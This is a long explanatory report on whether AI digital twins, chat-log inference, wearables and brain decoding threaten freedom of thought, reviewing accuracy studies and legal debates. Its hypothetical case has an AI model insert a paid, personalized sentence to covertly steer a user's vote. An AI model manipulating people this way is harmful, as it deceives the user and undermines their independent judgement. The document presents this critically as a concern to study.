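# Advanced AI, models of individual minds, and freedom of thought

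## How a model of a person could threaten freedom of thought

Freedom of thought is the human right to form and hold beliefs and opinions without interference. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 lists it alongside freedom of conscience and religion. The drafters never defined it, and courts have seldom had to. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from the human rights office (ODIHR) of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), attributes the long neglect of the right to a sense that it was self-evident.

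Artificial intelligence has revived interest in freedom of thought. AI systems can build a computer model of a person that predicts what that person will think, answer, feel or choose. They build it from the data people leave on their devices and, increasingly, from signals from their bodies and brains. The worry is that whoever holds such a model could learn a person's opinions without asking, or change them without the person noticing.

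### One voter and her data

Ruth, a hypothetical voter, lives in a town that will vote in six weeks on whether to close its main street to cars. She leans toward no.

For a year Ruth has used an AI assistant for recipes, letters to her landlord, her insomnia and the practical side of her mother's hip operation. The company behind the assistant keeps all of it in a behavior log, a record of what someone has done on a device or service. ODIHR explains that companies already combine logs of shopping and browsing with age, location and past purchases to build customer profiles, and that the targeting that follows produces new data for the next round.

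The assistant runs on a language model. Engineers make one by having a program predict the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions gradually improve. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Its output depends on the text it receives. If the company puts a year of Ruth's messages in front of the question "How would this person vote on the street?", the answer will be about Ruth, or at least about somebody who writes like her, and nobody has to compile a psychological file first. Researchers call a language model a digital twin when they give it one person's data and ask it to answer new questions as that person would.

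In spring Ruth connects her watch, and the company gets her heart rate, minute by minute. It can now line up her pulse with her conversations and see that it climbed when she wrote about her mother's clinic. (It also climbs on the stairs.)

Then she buys a headband marketed for better sleep. Its electrodes detect faint voltages from large groups of brain cells through her scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). The recordings are neural data, which means data obtained by measuring the activity of the nervous system. Such wearables are increasingly available for wellness, gaming and productivity, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), a news story on a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. Guterres warned that governments could obtain such recordings, or that they could be used as evidence in court.

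Finally, the campaign for closing the street pays the company to change Ruth's mind. The next time she asks about parking near the clinic, the reply mentions that the street plan includes drop-off bays at the clinic door. This is true, and she may be glad to know it, but she does not know that someone paid for the sentence or that the software chose it because of what she had written about her mother.

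The clinic sentence involves both steering and personalization. Steering is choosing what a person sees or hears to move their beliefs or choices toward a set target. Personalization is adapting the message to information about the recipient.

### The argument in four premises

The case for alarm about Ruth, set out in full, goes like this:

1. AI can model individual minds with growing accuracy.
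2. A better model of a person gives whoever holds it more power to steer that person.
3. Some of this steering, or the inference about the person's mind itself, is wrongful in a way that ordinary persuasion is not.
4. It therefore invades freedom of thought, and present law does not adequately prevent it.

ODIHR combines the two empirical premises in one sentence, saying that as companies and governments gain more data on individuals' behavior and preferences, the potential to influence or even manipulate their innermost thoughts has also grown. Only measurement can show how much that potential grows with each added year of chats, or with the headband.

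Evidence on accuracy comes from studies that compare a computer's predictions with what the person answers or does, and from studies that infer mental states from brain or body recordings. A raw score in such a study can mislead. If 65 percent of people in Ruth's neighborhood oppose the closure, a program that predicts "no" for everyone there is right 65 percent of the time without using any data about her. Ruth's data are useful only to the extent that they raise accuracy above 65 percent.

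Persuasion experiments test whether a model of a person gives its user power to steer that person. No experiment can show that such steering is wrongful, because that depends on what separates manipulation from persuasion. But experiments can supply facts needed to draw that distinction, such as whether people notice the attempt. The evidence for the legal premise is treaties, statutes and court decisions, and records of who enforces them.

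### Predicting, decoding and steering

People who talk about "mind-reading" AI tend to treat predicting an opinion, decoding a mental state and changing a belief as the same thing. Any of these can happen without the others, as a few variations on Ruth's story show.

Suppose the company only calculates a 70 percent probability that Ruth will vote no. The number reflects how people with records like hers tend to answer. Ruth may not have made up her mind or even heard about the vote. In *Freedom of thought*, a report he wrote as UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, Shaheed (2021) observed that predictive systems by their nature do not reveal "actual" thoughts, though they may be able to infer them. The calculation also doesn't change her opinion. A neighbor who sees her park on the main street every morning could make much the same guess.

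Decoding means inferring what someone perceives, feels or says silently to themselves from recordings of their brain or body. Suppose the company infers from Ruth's headband data that her attention sharpened while she was reading about the street plan. If the inference is right, the company has learned something about her state of mind at that moment. It still does not know how she will vote, because both supporters and opponents of the plan can read closely, and it has not influenced her.

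How far decoding can go is disputed, but nobody in this literature describes a headband that transcribes thoughts. In 2021 Shaheed wrote that results were impressive under tightly controlled laboratory conditions but far less accurate outside them, and that systems reportedly could not decode thoughts passively unless researchers had defined them in advance. In 2025 ODIHR wrote that full thought-reading was still not possible, but that AI was making inferences about mental states more nuanced. Even Klawans (2026), in *The UN warns about ‘mind-reading’ technology*, an article about the alarm over Guterres's report, told readers that their inner thoughts were mostly safe for now.

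In another version of the case, the company uses no data. The campaign buys one well-argued paragraph, and the assistant shows it to every user in town who asks about traffic. Ruth reads it and switches to yes. The company has steered her without predicting or decoding anything, much as a good leaflet would have.

Critics worry about how these steps connect. In The Breaker's interview *‘Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation’*, the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre says that inferences about a person determine what information reaches her and how it is delivered, and shape how a companion chatbot replies to her. But success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. A company might predict Ruth's vote perfectly without knowing what would change it, or detect that she is upset but guess wrongly at the reason.

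A wrong guess can still hurt Ruth. If the company passes its 70 percent figure to the town hall, an official who favors the plan could quietly drop her from a residents' panel because of an opinion she may not hold. Shaheed argues that punishing people for their thoughts may violate the right whether or not those thoughts were identified correctly. He cites an Indian court that sentenced a murder defendant to life in prison after accepting a form of brain imaging as evidence that she had lied about her memories. The accuracy of such methods was heavily contested.

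Alegre (2022) goes further in *Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum*, arguing that an attempt to get inside someone's mind can violate the right even if it fails. Her argument therefore depends much less on accurate models and effective steering, and evidence that the technology works badly does not refute it. Such evidence does affect how much harm to expect, since a failed attempt on Ruth may wrong her but will not change the result of the town's vote.

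### How an experiment measures steering

If Ruth changes her mind, that alone proves little about the assistant's influence, since her sister may have persuaded her. Researchers address this problem by comparing groups of people.

Suppose researchers recruit 10,000 voters and a computer randomly assigns half of them to talk with an assistant that argues for closing a street. The other half, the control group, talk with the assistant about cooking. Afterwards, everyone states how they would vote. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be similar on average in age, temperament, prior opinion and even traits nobody thought to measure. Any difference in voting intentions too large to be chance can then be attributed to the conversation.

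Say 46 percent of the control group would vote yes, against 50 percent of those who heard the argument. The persuasive effect is the difference, 4 percentage points. A headline might instead report that the yes vote grew by nearly 9 percent, since 4 is about 9 percent of 46. The effect is a net gain of four yes votes for every hundred people who had the conversation. Some of them may have moved toward no, and we can't tell from the figure whether Ruth changed her mind.

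In the town's vote, an effect of that size would turn a 46–54 defeat into a tie if every voter had the conversation and the effect lasted. Both conditions are hard to meet. An answer given a minute after a chat may not last the six weeks until polling day, so the timing of the question matters. Many experiments also ask for a rating from 0 to 100 instead of a vote. A 4-point effect then means only that the average rating rose by four, which could happen without anyone switching from no to yes.

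Testing whether Ruth's data made the assistant more persuasive requires another group of 5,000 people, who get the same assistant without any personal information. Imagine that 49 percent of them would vote yes, against 50 percent where the assistant had the data. Most of the change would then have come from the conversation itself, and personalization would seem to have added one point. But with 5,000 people in each group, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is about two points either way, so the extra point could easily be noise. Halving that margin would take four times as many people. A small advantage from personal data is therefore hard to detect or rule out, yet the premise that better models of people give more power to steer them depends on this comparison.

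### The inner sphere

Lawyers call a person's private thoughts, beliefs and opinions the *forum internum*, and their outward expression the *forum externum*. International law treats freedom of thought in the *forum internum* as an absolute right, which no public interest can justify limiting. So although a town may stop Ruth from campaigning through a loudspeaker at two in the morning, it may not penalize her for privately opposing the plan.

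Saying that an act invades freedom of thought is therefore a much stronger claim than saying it is wrongful. If the town council itself had paid to steer Ruth, and this counted as interference with the *forum internum*, the council could not defend itself by pointing to cleaner air or fewer accidents. The category therefore cannot include every influence on a mind, and the people who want the right enforced accept this. ODIHR says that freedom of thought gives no immunity from other people's ideas or from everyday persuasion. The type of device does not decide the matter either. Alegre does not consider brain-computer interfaces, which link brain activity directly to machines, to be inherently violations, according to a summary of her July 2026 keynote in Open Knowledge Foundation's *The future of freedom of thought* (2026). She wants clear limits on what companies may infer with them and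 on how companies may use them to influence people.

Supporters of the separate claim that present law falls short do not all mean the same thing by it. In 2025, ODIHR found no single, universal, legally binding standard on AI that protects human rights. Guterres's report recommends that states prohibit coercive uses of neurotechnology in their justice systems, including decoding that claims to read thoughts. But its recommendations do not bind governments (Inside BCI, *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems*, 2026), so they would not fill that gap. Alegre sees less need for new law. She told The Breaker that the real gap is access to justice, since a right helps only those who can afford to sue. Ruth would have a more basic difficulty because she does not know that anything happened.

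### Who presses the argument, and who doubts it

Alegre argues that existing human rights law already forbids manipulation of thought and that the United Nations should build a practical framework to enforce that law. In *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI*, Farahany (2023) wants the law to recognize rights against mental manipulation as part of "cognitive liberty", a broad right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experience. ODIHR urges governments to regulate AI and neurotechnology and to include freedom of thought in human rights assessments of these systems.

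Some skeptics doubt that the models are accurate about individuals, since a system that predicts well across thousands of people may still predict Ruth poorly. Others accept that the models are accurate but argue that their effects may be small or may fade before anyone votes. Defenders of free speech object that a rule strict enough to prohibit the clinic sentence might also stop a canvasser who knows Ruth's mother from mentioning the drop-off bays on the doorstep.

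## Predicting a person's opinions from digital records

### Traits from likes, posts and chats

Researchers were inferring private traits from digital records well before anyone could chat with a language model. In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues predicted people's politics, personality and other traits from their Facebook Likes. To do this, they needed data on thousands of people whose Likes and traits they already knew, so that a program could learn which Likes went with which trait. A language model's training text already contains many such associations, so anyone can paste in a person's messages and ask about that person's traits without first collecting a training set.

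*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the language model GPT-4o could guess people's political party from their online posts. The posts came from 3,511 self-declared Republicans and Democrats on Debate.org and about 2,000 Reddit users, half of them well-liked regulars in a conservative community and half in a Democratic one. The model was given only posts not filed under politics, such as those about religion, health or films.

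The model judged each text separately and rated its own confidence, and the researchers took the majority verdict among the texts with the highest ratings. They scored the results with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Tossing a coin would score 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. It scored only 0.606 when judging Reddit texts one at a time, so most of its advantage over chance came from combining weak hints, and a long behavior log contains many of those. The best conventional classifiers trained for the task scored 0.612 on single Debate.org texts and 0.579 on single Reddit texts. On Debate.org, posts about religion predicted a person's party almost as well as posts about politics did, while posts about sports and fashion predicted it less well.

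These scores are good, but they come from an easy version of the problem. Everyone in the two samples was a partisan, and the only possible answers were Republican and Democrat. The researchers chose Reddit users whose comments fellow partisans had upvoted. Ruth, who leans against a street closure and may not like either party, would be harder to classify.

Her log also contains much less argument, since she mostly asks about recipes and insomnia. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who donated them and filled in a questionnaire. About a third of the messages contained personal information, most often about work, study or daily habits. Roughly one message in two hundred contained political views.

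Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which people stated their age, gender, religion or background, and gave the rest to Llama 3.3, a language model that anyone can download. The model predicted country with an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.52 for a conventional classifier trained on the same histories and 0.26 for always naming the largest group. For gender, the scores were 0.76, 0.64 and 0.52. The language model was barely ahead of the classifier on age bracket, where the scores were 0.51, 0.48 and 0.23.

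The averages hide lopsided errors. The model classed half of the women as men, often because they had asked about programming or finance, and it put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It does well on people who fit its stereotypes, such as men who write software, but the same stereotypes lead it to misclassify women who do.

For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also tried to infer whether each person had voted for the ruling party, the main opposition or another party in the 2024 general election. This is the chat-log result closest to Ruth's case, and it is weak. Predictions from chat histories had an F1 score of 0.52, compared with 0.46 from Google searches and 0.29 from YouTube viewing. Zaman and Garimella report no baseline, but if seven in ten of these people had voted for the ruling party, guessing that party every time would have scored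 about 0.58.

Personality is also hard to infer, at least from ordinary talk. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had three language models infer personality from 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences. They compared the models' output with a short personality test that each person had taken in the same session. They concluded that the models' ability was limited, and they urged caution in clinical use.

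### Twins built from interviews

A digital twin has to predict a person's answers to hundreds of questions, not just their political party. The most accurate twins so far are based on what people said when they talked about themselves at length.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built digital twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours. It first asked for their life story, then moved on to topics such as race and experiences of arrest, improvising follow-up questions. Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words. Afterwards they answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played economic games for real money.

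The researchers questioned a twin by giving a language model the whole interview transcript and telling it to answer as the person interviewed. They scored 150 questions from the survey, after dropping 27 that nearly repeated something in the interview. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the option the person had picked.

A twin should not be expected to score 100 percent, because people don't always give the same answers twice. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer as before 79.5 percent of the time. Park and colleagues therefore defined normalized accuracy as the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. A score of 1.0 means that the twin predicted the person's answers as accurately as the person reproduced them two weeks later.

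Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, quote normalized scores from an earlier version of the study, which were 0.83 for twins built from interviews, 0.86 with survey answers added and 0.74 for twins given only demographic facts. Park and colleagues have since rerun everything with the newer model Claude Opus 5.5 and now report the raw percentages first. The last column below divides those percentages by 79.5.

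| Prediction based on | Matches the person's answer | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

A normalized score of 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 0.75. Guessing the most common answer is about 20 percentage points less accurate than people are at repeating their own answers. The interview closes half of that gap, and the interview plus survey answers closes two thirds.

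In a check on 200 participants, AI twins built from demographic data agreed with the people they were supposed to represent 61 percent of the time, and with a twin that had no personal data 75 percent of the time. Twins built with interviews and surveys agreed more often with the people they represented (73 percent) than with the twin that had no personal data (64 percent).

The useful part of an interview seems to be the facts it contains. When the researchers reduced the transcripts to bullet points, which removed each person's way of talking, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent. Sometimes the transcript contained the answer because the person had mentioned it while talking about something else, but more often the model had to infer it. For example, someone who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work.

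The twins were bad at predicting choices in the economic games, in which people decided how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the twins with the most data were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for simply predicting the sample average for everyone. The participants' own repeat choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Two hours of talk therefore helped to predict what people would say about politics and religion, but not how they would play these games.

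Three of the researchers later founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behavior and raised $100 million in February 2026. They designed the study and collected its data before then.

Few companies have a two-hour interview with each customer. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested whether ordinary accumulated data could be used instead, drawing on a German panel study that has questioned the same households for decades. Their best twins of 500 panel members reached an accuracy of 78.8 percent on 183 questions the models had not seen. Accuracy here measures how close a prediction was to the person's real answer, so a typical prediction missed by about a fifth of the answer scale. A more informative measure is the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers on a given question, which reached 0.59. A correlation of 0 would mean the predictions gave no indication of who would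 answer higher or lower, and 1 would mean they ranked everyone correctly. The panel covers work, family, household equipment and use of time, and a person's answers about one of these may well help predict their answers about another. Unlike Ruth's letters to her landlord, though, the panel data are still answers to survey questions.

### Centaur and the missing mind

To build the model Centaur, developers instead took an existing language model, Llama 3.1, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They transcribed each participant's whole session into a single plain-text document. In a gambling task, for instance, the text records which slot machine the participant chose each time and what it paid out, and Centaur predicts the next choice.

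Even critics of Centaur accept that it outperformed the specialized models psychologists had built for individual tasks. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) grant this but reject the idea that it brings anyone closer to a theory of how people think. A theory of memory rules out certain results, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur would learn to reproduce that pattern as readily as the real one if it were in the training data. They conclude that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behavior without cognition.

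Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, compare Centaur to an airplane, which flies without working like a bird. They also gave other language models a description of one well-known learning experiment, without training them on people's choices in it. In some comparisons, those models matched human behavior about as closely as Centaur did. A close match therefore can't show that a program goes through the same steps as a person.

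How much this matters for Ruth depends on whether the complaint is that a company can predict her vote or that it has read her mind. A company doesn't need a theory of her mind to predict her vote, just as an insurer doesn't need a theory of driving to estimate a driver's risk, so accurate predictions would not show that the company had read her mind.

Centaur's success is also little evidence that a program can predict opinions, because it comes from laboratory tasks in which the program could use the participant's earlier choices in the same task. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that, in later work by Centaur's developers, telling an ordinary chat model what kind of person to imitate did not improve its predictions of individuals on such tasks.

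### How a twin can score high with little personal information

The strongest evidence against accurate digital twins comes from researchers who set out to use them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) draws on Twin-2K-500, a public dataset on about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers invited participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and put the same questions to the participants' digital twins.

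Each twin's score measures how close its answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin gets 0.833. Over the new studies the twins averaged 0.748, while random answers averaged 0.629. The same language model averaged 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts. The difference between 0.746 and the full twins' score could easily be chance, so the other 500 or so answers added almost nothing on this measure. They did help somewhat in telling people apart, as the average correlation on a given question was 0.20 with all the data and 0.145 with demographics alone.

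Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, work out what is going on. They break every answer into parts:

*answer = item mean + stable personal deviation + noise*

The item mean is the average answer to the question. The stable personal deviation is how far a person's answer reliably falls above or below that average. Noise is whatever changes when the person answers the same question again, because of mood, inattention or a weak opinion. Only the stable deviation is about Ruth in particular. A model that predicts the item means accurately will score well on most measures even if it contains no information about her.

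An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose Ruth and her twin rate four proposals from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for).

| Proposal | Town average | Ruth | Her twin | Ruth's deviation | Twin's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the main street to cars | 45 | 30 | 46 | −15 | +1 |
| Open the library on Sundays | 70 | 85 | 71 | +15 | +1 |
| Pay for New Year fireworks | 55 | 45 | 54 | −10 | −1 |
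| Ban dogs from the playground | 60 | 70 | 59 | +10 | −1 |

The twin's answers differ from Ruth's by 16, 14, 9 and 11 points, an average of 12.5, so its accuracy is 87.5 out of 100. If Ruth's own answers differed by an average of 8 points when she was asked again, her consistency would be 92 and the twin's normalized accuracy would be 87.5/92, or 0.95. The correlation between her answers and the twin's across the four proposals is 0.97, and a company could advertise any of these three figures.

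Yet the correlation between the last two columns is exactly zero. Using the town average as the prediction would also have missed by 12.5 points. The twin correctly places Ruth below 50 on the street question, but only because the town as a whole leans that way.

Ahn and colleagues analyzed 49 questions that participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variance in how far people's answers deviated from the average answer, 61.2 percent was stable and 38.8 percent was noise. No model can predict noise, so the most any model could explain is 61.2 percent. The predictions of the participants' digital twins explained 5.28 percent, which is about 9 percent of that maximum.

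The same twins score high on the usual measure, but predicting the average answer for everybody scores higher. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, the twins' accuracy was 72.65 out of 100, compared with 81.63 for people repeating their own answers, which gives a normalized accuracy of 0.89. Predicting the average scored 75.56, or 0.93 when normalized. The average beat the language model in all four datasets they examined.

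The twins carried some information about the people they modeled, but very little. When the researchers shuffled the predictions in Peng and colleagues' studies so that each was matched with the wrong person, the share of variance explained dropped from 4.44 percent to almost zero.

Most of what the twins missed was specific to particular questions. Some people give higher ratings than others to nearly everything, and this general tendency made up 6.4 of the 61.2 points. The other 54.8 points were specific to the question, as when someone likes street markets but can't stand fireworks. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency and about a tenth of the specific part.

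None of this is a reanalysis of Park and colleagues' data, and it would be wrong to apply the 9 percent to their twins, which beat the most common answer by more than 13 points on the General Social Survey. Those twins had richer material and a stronger model, and the survey covers many subjects that come up when people tell their life story. The warning about measures does apply, however. In Park and colleagues' personality test, demographic facts alone produced a correlation of 0.73 between predicted and actual traits, but the average error was 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as giving everyone the average score. With interviews and surveys, the error fell to 0.47. The participants' own retest error was 0.30, so on this test the personal data closed about half the gap between 0.65 and 0.30.

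Ahn and colleagues also found an exception that is important for freedom of thought, in ten questions that asked whether participants supported certain policies. On these, the question-specific differences that the twins captured accounted for 13.4 percent of the variance, roughly a quarter of the stable part. On 29 questions from other tasks, they accounted for 0.4 percent. People's views on one policy tend to go with their views on others and with their party, so a record that contains some of these can help a model predict the rest. Ruth's opinion on closing the street is a policy opinion, so a twin would probably predict it better than it would predict whether she will buy a particular brand of juice.

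### Missing data or weak models?

If twins do poorly because the models make bad use of good records, the next generation of models may fix the problem, but a better model will not help if the records do not contain the answer. Ahn and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but there is some evidence for each.

Language models don't use all the predictive information in these records. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple regression, a standard statistical formula that gives each piece of a person's record a weight, to the same records the twins had used. It explained 15.35 percent of the variance in Twin-2K-500, almost three times as much as the language model did. The comparison slightly favors the regression, which learned its weights from other participants' answers to the very question it was predicting, while the language model had no such answers.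 But a company with millions of users could easily ask a few thousand of them about the street and use their answers to estimate everyone else's.

Park and colleagues' results were similar. When they trained a smaller model on interviews and surveys together with other participants' answers to the target questions, its accuracy rose to 75.2 percent, above the 72.8 percent of Claude Opus 5.5. When demographic facts replaced the interviews and surveys, accuracy was only 62.2 percent, so the model needed both the personal data and the other participants' answers. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, however, two models trained on people's earlier answers were worse at distinguishing individuals on new questions than they had been before the training.

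Choosing the right data helps too. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, predicted whether people would buy various products at a given price. A small language model with a person's complete survey history was right 57.3 percent of the time. When it was instead given seven answers about thrift and taste in brands, with a rule for when each should count, its accuracy rose to 62.3 percent. Larger models with the full history were not consistently more accurate. The test was small, with 30 people and 20 products. Participants gave the same answer twice 85 percent of the time, so most of the gap between the model's accuracy and their own consistency remained.

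The regression's 15.35 percent is only a quarter of the 61.2 percent ceiling, which suggests that a lot is missing from the records themselves. A more flexible method might find more, but Park and colleagues' interviews suggest how limited even a rich source can be. They estimate that a two-hour interview contains the answers to about 10 percent of survey questions and a basis for inferring another 40 percent, but offers neither for the remaining half. By contrast, in Ahn and colleagues' data, a person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent of the stable, question-specific differences, while the twin recovered 10 percent.

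Asking people their opinions still works far better than inferring them. This is some comfort to Ruth, but a behavior log also contains whatever she has said outright. If she has had the assistant help her write a letter to the council against the street closure, the company can find her opinion by searching the log, without needing a twin.

For behavior logs, the claim that AI can model individual minds with growing accuracy is partly right. A long log is good evidence of someone's country and gender, if they fit the patterns the model relies on, and it can often reveal which party a committed partisan supports. It should also give a useful but unreliable estimate of a person's views on policy, especially if the company can learn from other users who have stated theirs. For most other specific opinions, and for choices about money, current digital twins do little better than guessing the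 average answer, and sometimes do worse.

No experiment described here has built a twin from a log of someone's everyday behavior and tested it on hundreds of that person's opinions. Logs might work better than these results suggest, since they record what people do as well as what they say. Park and colleagues cite work in which researchers accurately predicted people's later behavior from records of their ordinary computer use. Whether a model of this quality would help anyone change Ruth's mind is a separate question, and a campaign may need little more than a rough idea of where she stands.

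## Inferring mental states from wearables and brain recordings

Ruth chooses what to type in a chat, but her watch and headband record changes in her body that she does not choose and may not notice, so they might reveal things she would never write down.

### What sensors on the body pick up

A watch measures heart rate by shining light into the skin and tracking how the reflection changes with each pulse of blood. Electrodes on a wristband can measure skin conductance, which rises as sweat glands become active. A camera can measure pupil width, which increases with mental effort and excitement. EEG picks up brain rhythms that slow as a person gets drowsy, along with much larger voltages from blinks and clenched jaws.

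All of these signals also have physical causes. Coffee and fever raise the heart rate, hot weather makes people sweat, and a dim room widens the pupils more than a hard sum does. Even when the cause is mental, the signal mostly shows how strongly someone is reacting and very little about why. Ruth's pulse might rise by ten beats a minute whether she is angry about the street plan or delighted with it.

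Software that infers mental states therefore has to learn from recordings of people whose situation the researchers already know. Much of this work is on stress. In *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing*, Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2025) fitted 46 healthy volunteers with a wristband that recorded pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. The volunteers first did calm tasks, such as watching a soothing video, and then stressful ones, such as recalling a distressing memory. The researchers trained a model on 32 of the volunteers and tested it on the other 14 and on several groups in other conditions. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of stressful moments and the share of calm moments that the model gets right.

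| Who wore the wristband | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anyone, if the model only guesses | 50% |
| New healthy people, same laboratory tasks | 84% |
| Patients taking methadone, after their daily dose, same tasks | 78% |
| Patients taking methadone, before their daily dose, same tasks | 72% |
| Drivers on real roads | about 74% |
| Nurses at work | 62% |
| Two methadone patients, five days of ordinary life | 73% |

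The nurses' results are the best guide to Ruth's case, since the other result from ordinary life comes from only two people. The 62 percent for the nurses came from the best of the eleven methods that Xiao and colleagues tried, and the other ten scored between 57 and 59 percent. The methadone results show another difficulty. Opioids slow the heart and can increase sweating, so the same person's body may respond to stress differently at eight in the morning and at noon.

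Averages also hide large differences between people. *Volatile Organic Compounds for Stress Detection* describes a small 2025 study in which a model identified stress with 65 percent accuracy in people it had not trained on, but accuracy for individual participants ranged from 39 to 94 percent. A company using such a model could be wrong about some customers more often than not, without knowing which ones.

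A model meant to detect feelings may sometimes be detecting movement instead. In *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025), a model using only movement data sorted recordings into three classes with 89 percent accuracy. Using signals such as pulse instead gave at most 84 percent, and adding them to the movement data brought no improvement. The model may have learned how people moved during each task, which is of little use once they get up and go about their day.

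Results are no better for other states and datasets. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) reports average accuracy on new people of 71 percent for data on stress and exercise, 63 percent for exam performance and 50 percent for cognitive load. Cognitive load, or how hard someone is thinking, is the closest of these to attention. *DeepFeature* (2025) reports a score of 80 on WESAD, a laboratory dataset on stress, but only 55 on a second dataset, where guessing would score 50. WESAD also includes a session meant to amuse people, but Xiao and colleagues left it out and compared only calm with stress, so they didn't test whether their model could tell stress from amusement.

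A company could improve its model's inferences about Ruth by adjusting the model to her, if it knew how she felt at various times. Xiao and colleagues note that such data are scarce and that an adjusted model may fail when the person's circumstances change. Ruth's chats would supply some of the missing data. If she writes at midnight that she is too worried to sleep, the company can use her message to label that night's heart rate data.

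### From brain recordings to words

Researchers use brain decoding to infer something more specific than arousal, usually words or images. They first record a volunteer's brain activity while knowing exactly what the volunteer is hearing, seeing or imagining. They might use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where blood oxygen changes but lags seconds behind the brain's activity. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's faint magnetic fields, is much faster but needs a large scanner in a shielded room. Surgeons can also place electrodes on or in the brain.

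The researchers then train a program to link patterns in the recordings to words or pictures. It usually needs hours of data from the person whose brain activity it will decode, because no two brains are arranged quite alike. Finally, they record new activity from that person, and the program searches for the words or picture that best fit it. A language model often helps by favoring sentences that a person would plausibly say.

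Decoding language from brain recordings can mean picking a word from a list of candidates, transcribing a sentence exactly or recovering its rough meaning. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose lead authors work at a company in the field, distinguishes these tasks. It also distinguishes language that people hear or read from language they produce silently.

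The usual measure for transcription is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the true sentence. If Ruth thinks "close the main street to cars" and the program prints "close the main road to cars", it has made one error in six words, a word error rate of 17 percent.

Tang, LeBel and colleagues brought this research to wide attention in 2023 with a decoder for fMRI. A language model generated possible phrases, a second model predicted how the volunteer's brain would respond to each, and the decoder kept the phrases whose predicted responses best matched the scan. Its word error rate was 92 to 94 percent, but Andy Matuschak pointed out in notes on the study that this figure is misleading because the decoder was meant to capture the gist. If someone heard "I couldn't find anywhere to park" and the decoder produced "there was no place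 to leave the car", nearly every word would count as an error. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones noted that only three people took part, that each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, and that the output was still not always accurate.

An unwilling person could defeat this decoder. Tang and colleagues found that a decoder trained on other people's brains did barely better than chance. Volunteers could also spoil their own decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. The first protection has since weakened. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* describes a way to transfer a decoder from one person to another by matching their brain responses to silent films. The second person does not have to listen to hours of stories, but still has to lie in a scanner and watch the films.

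### Inner speech

The words people say silently to themselves are closer to what most of us mean by private thought. The best evidence on decoding them comes from volunteers with brain implants who have little or no intelligible speech because of paralysis. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four such people, who had small grids of electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement.

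Three of the participants imagined saying sentences shown on a screen, and a decoder turned the imagined speech into text in real time. The researchers trained the decoder on up to an hour of imagined speech per person, plus earlier recordings of the same person trying to speak aloud. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14, 24 and 33 percent. Two participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and their error rates ranged from 26 to 54 percent.

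Those participants were cooperating, so Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. One participant memorized a series of arrows, such as up, right, up. Decoders could tell the directions apart above chance, apparently because she was repeating them to herself. They could not do so when she memorized a similar series as a drawing of lines. Two others counted colored shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

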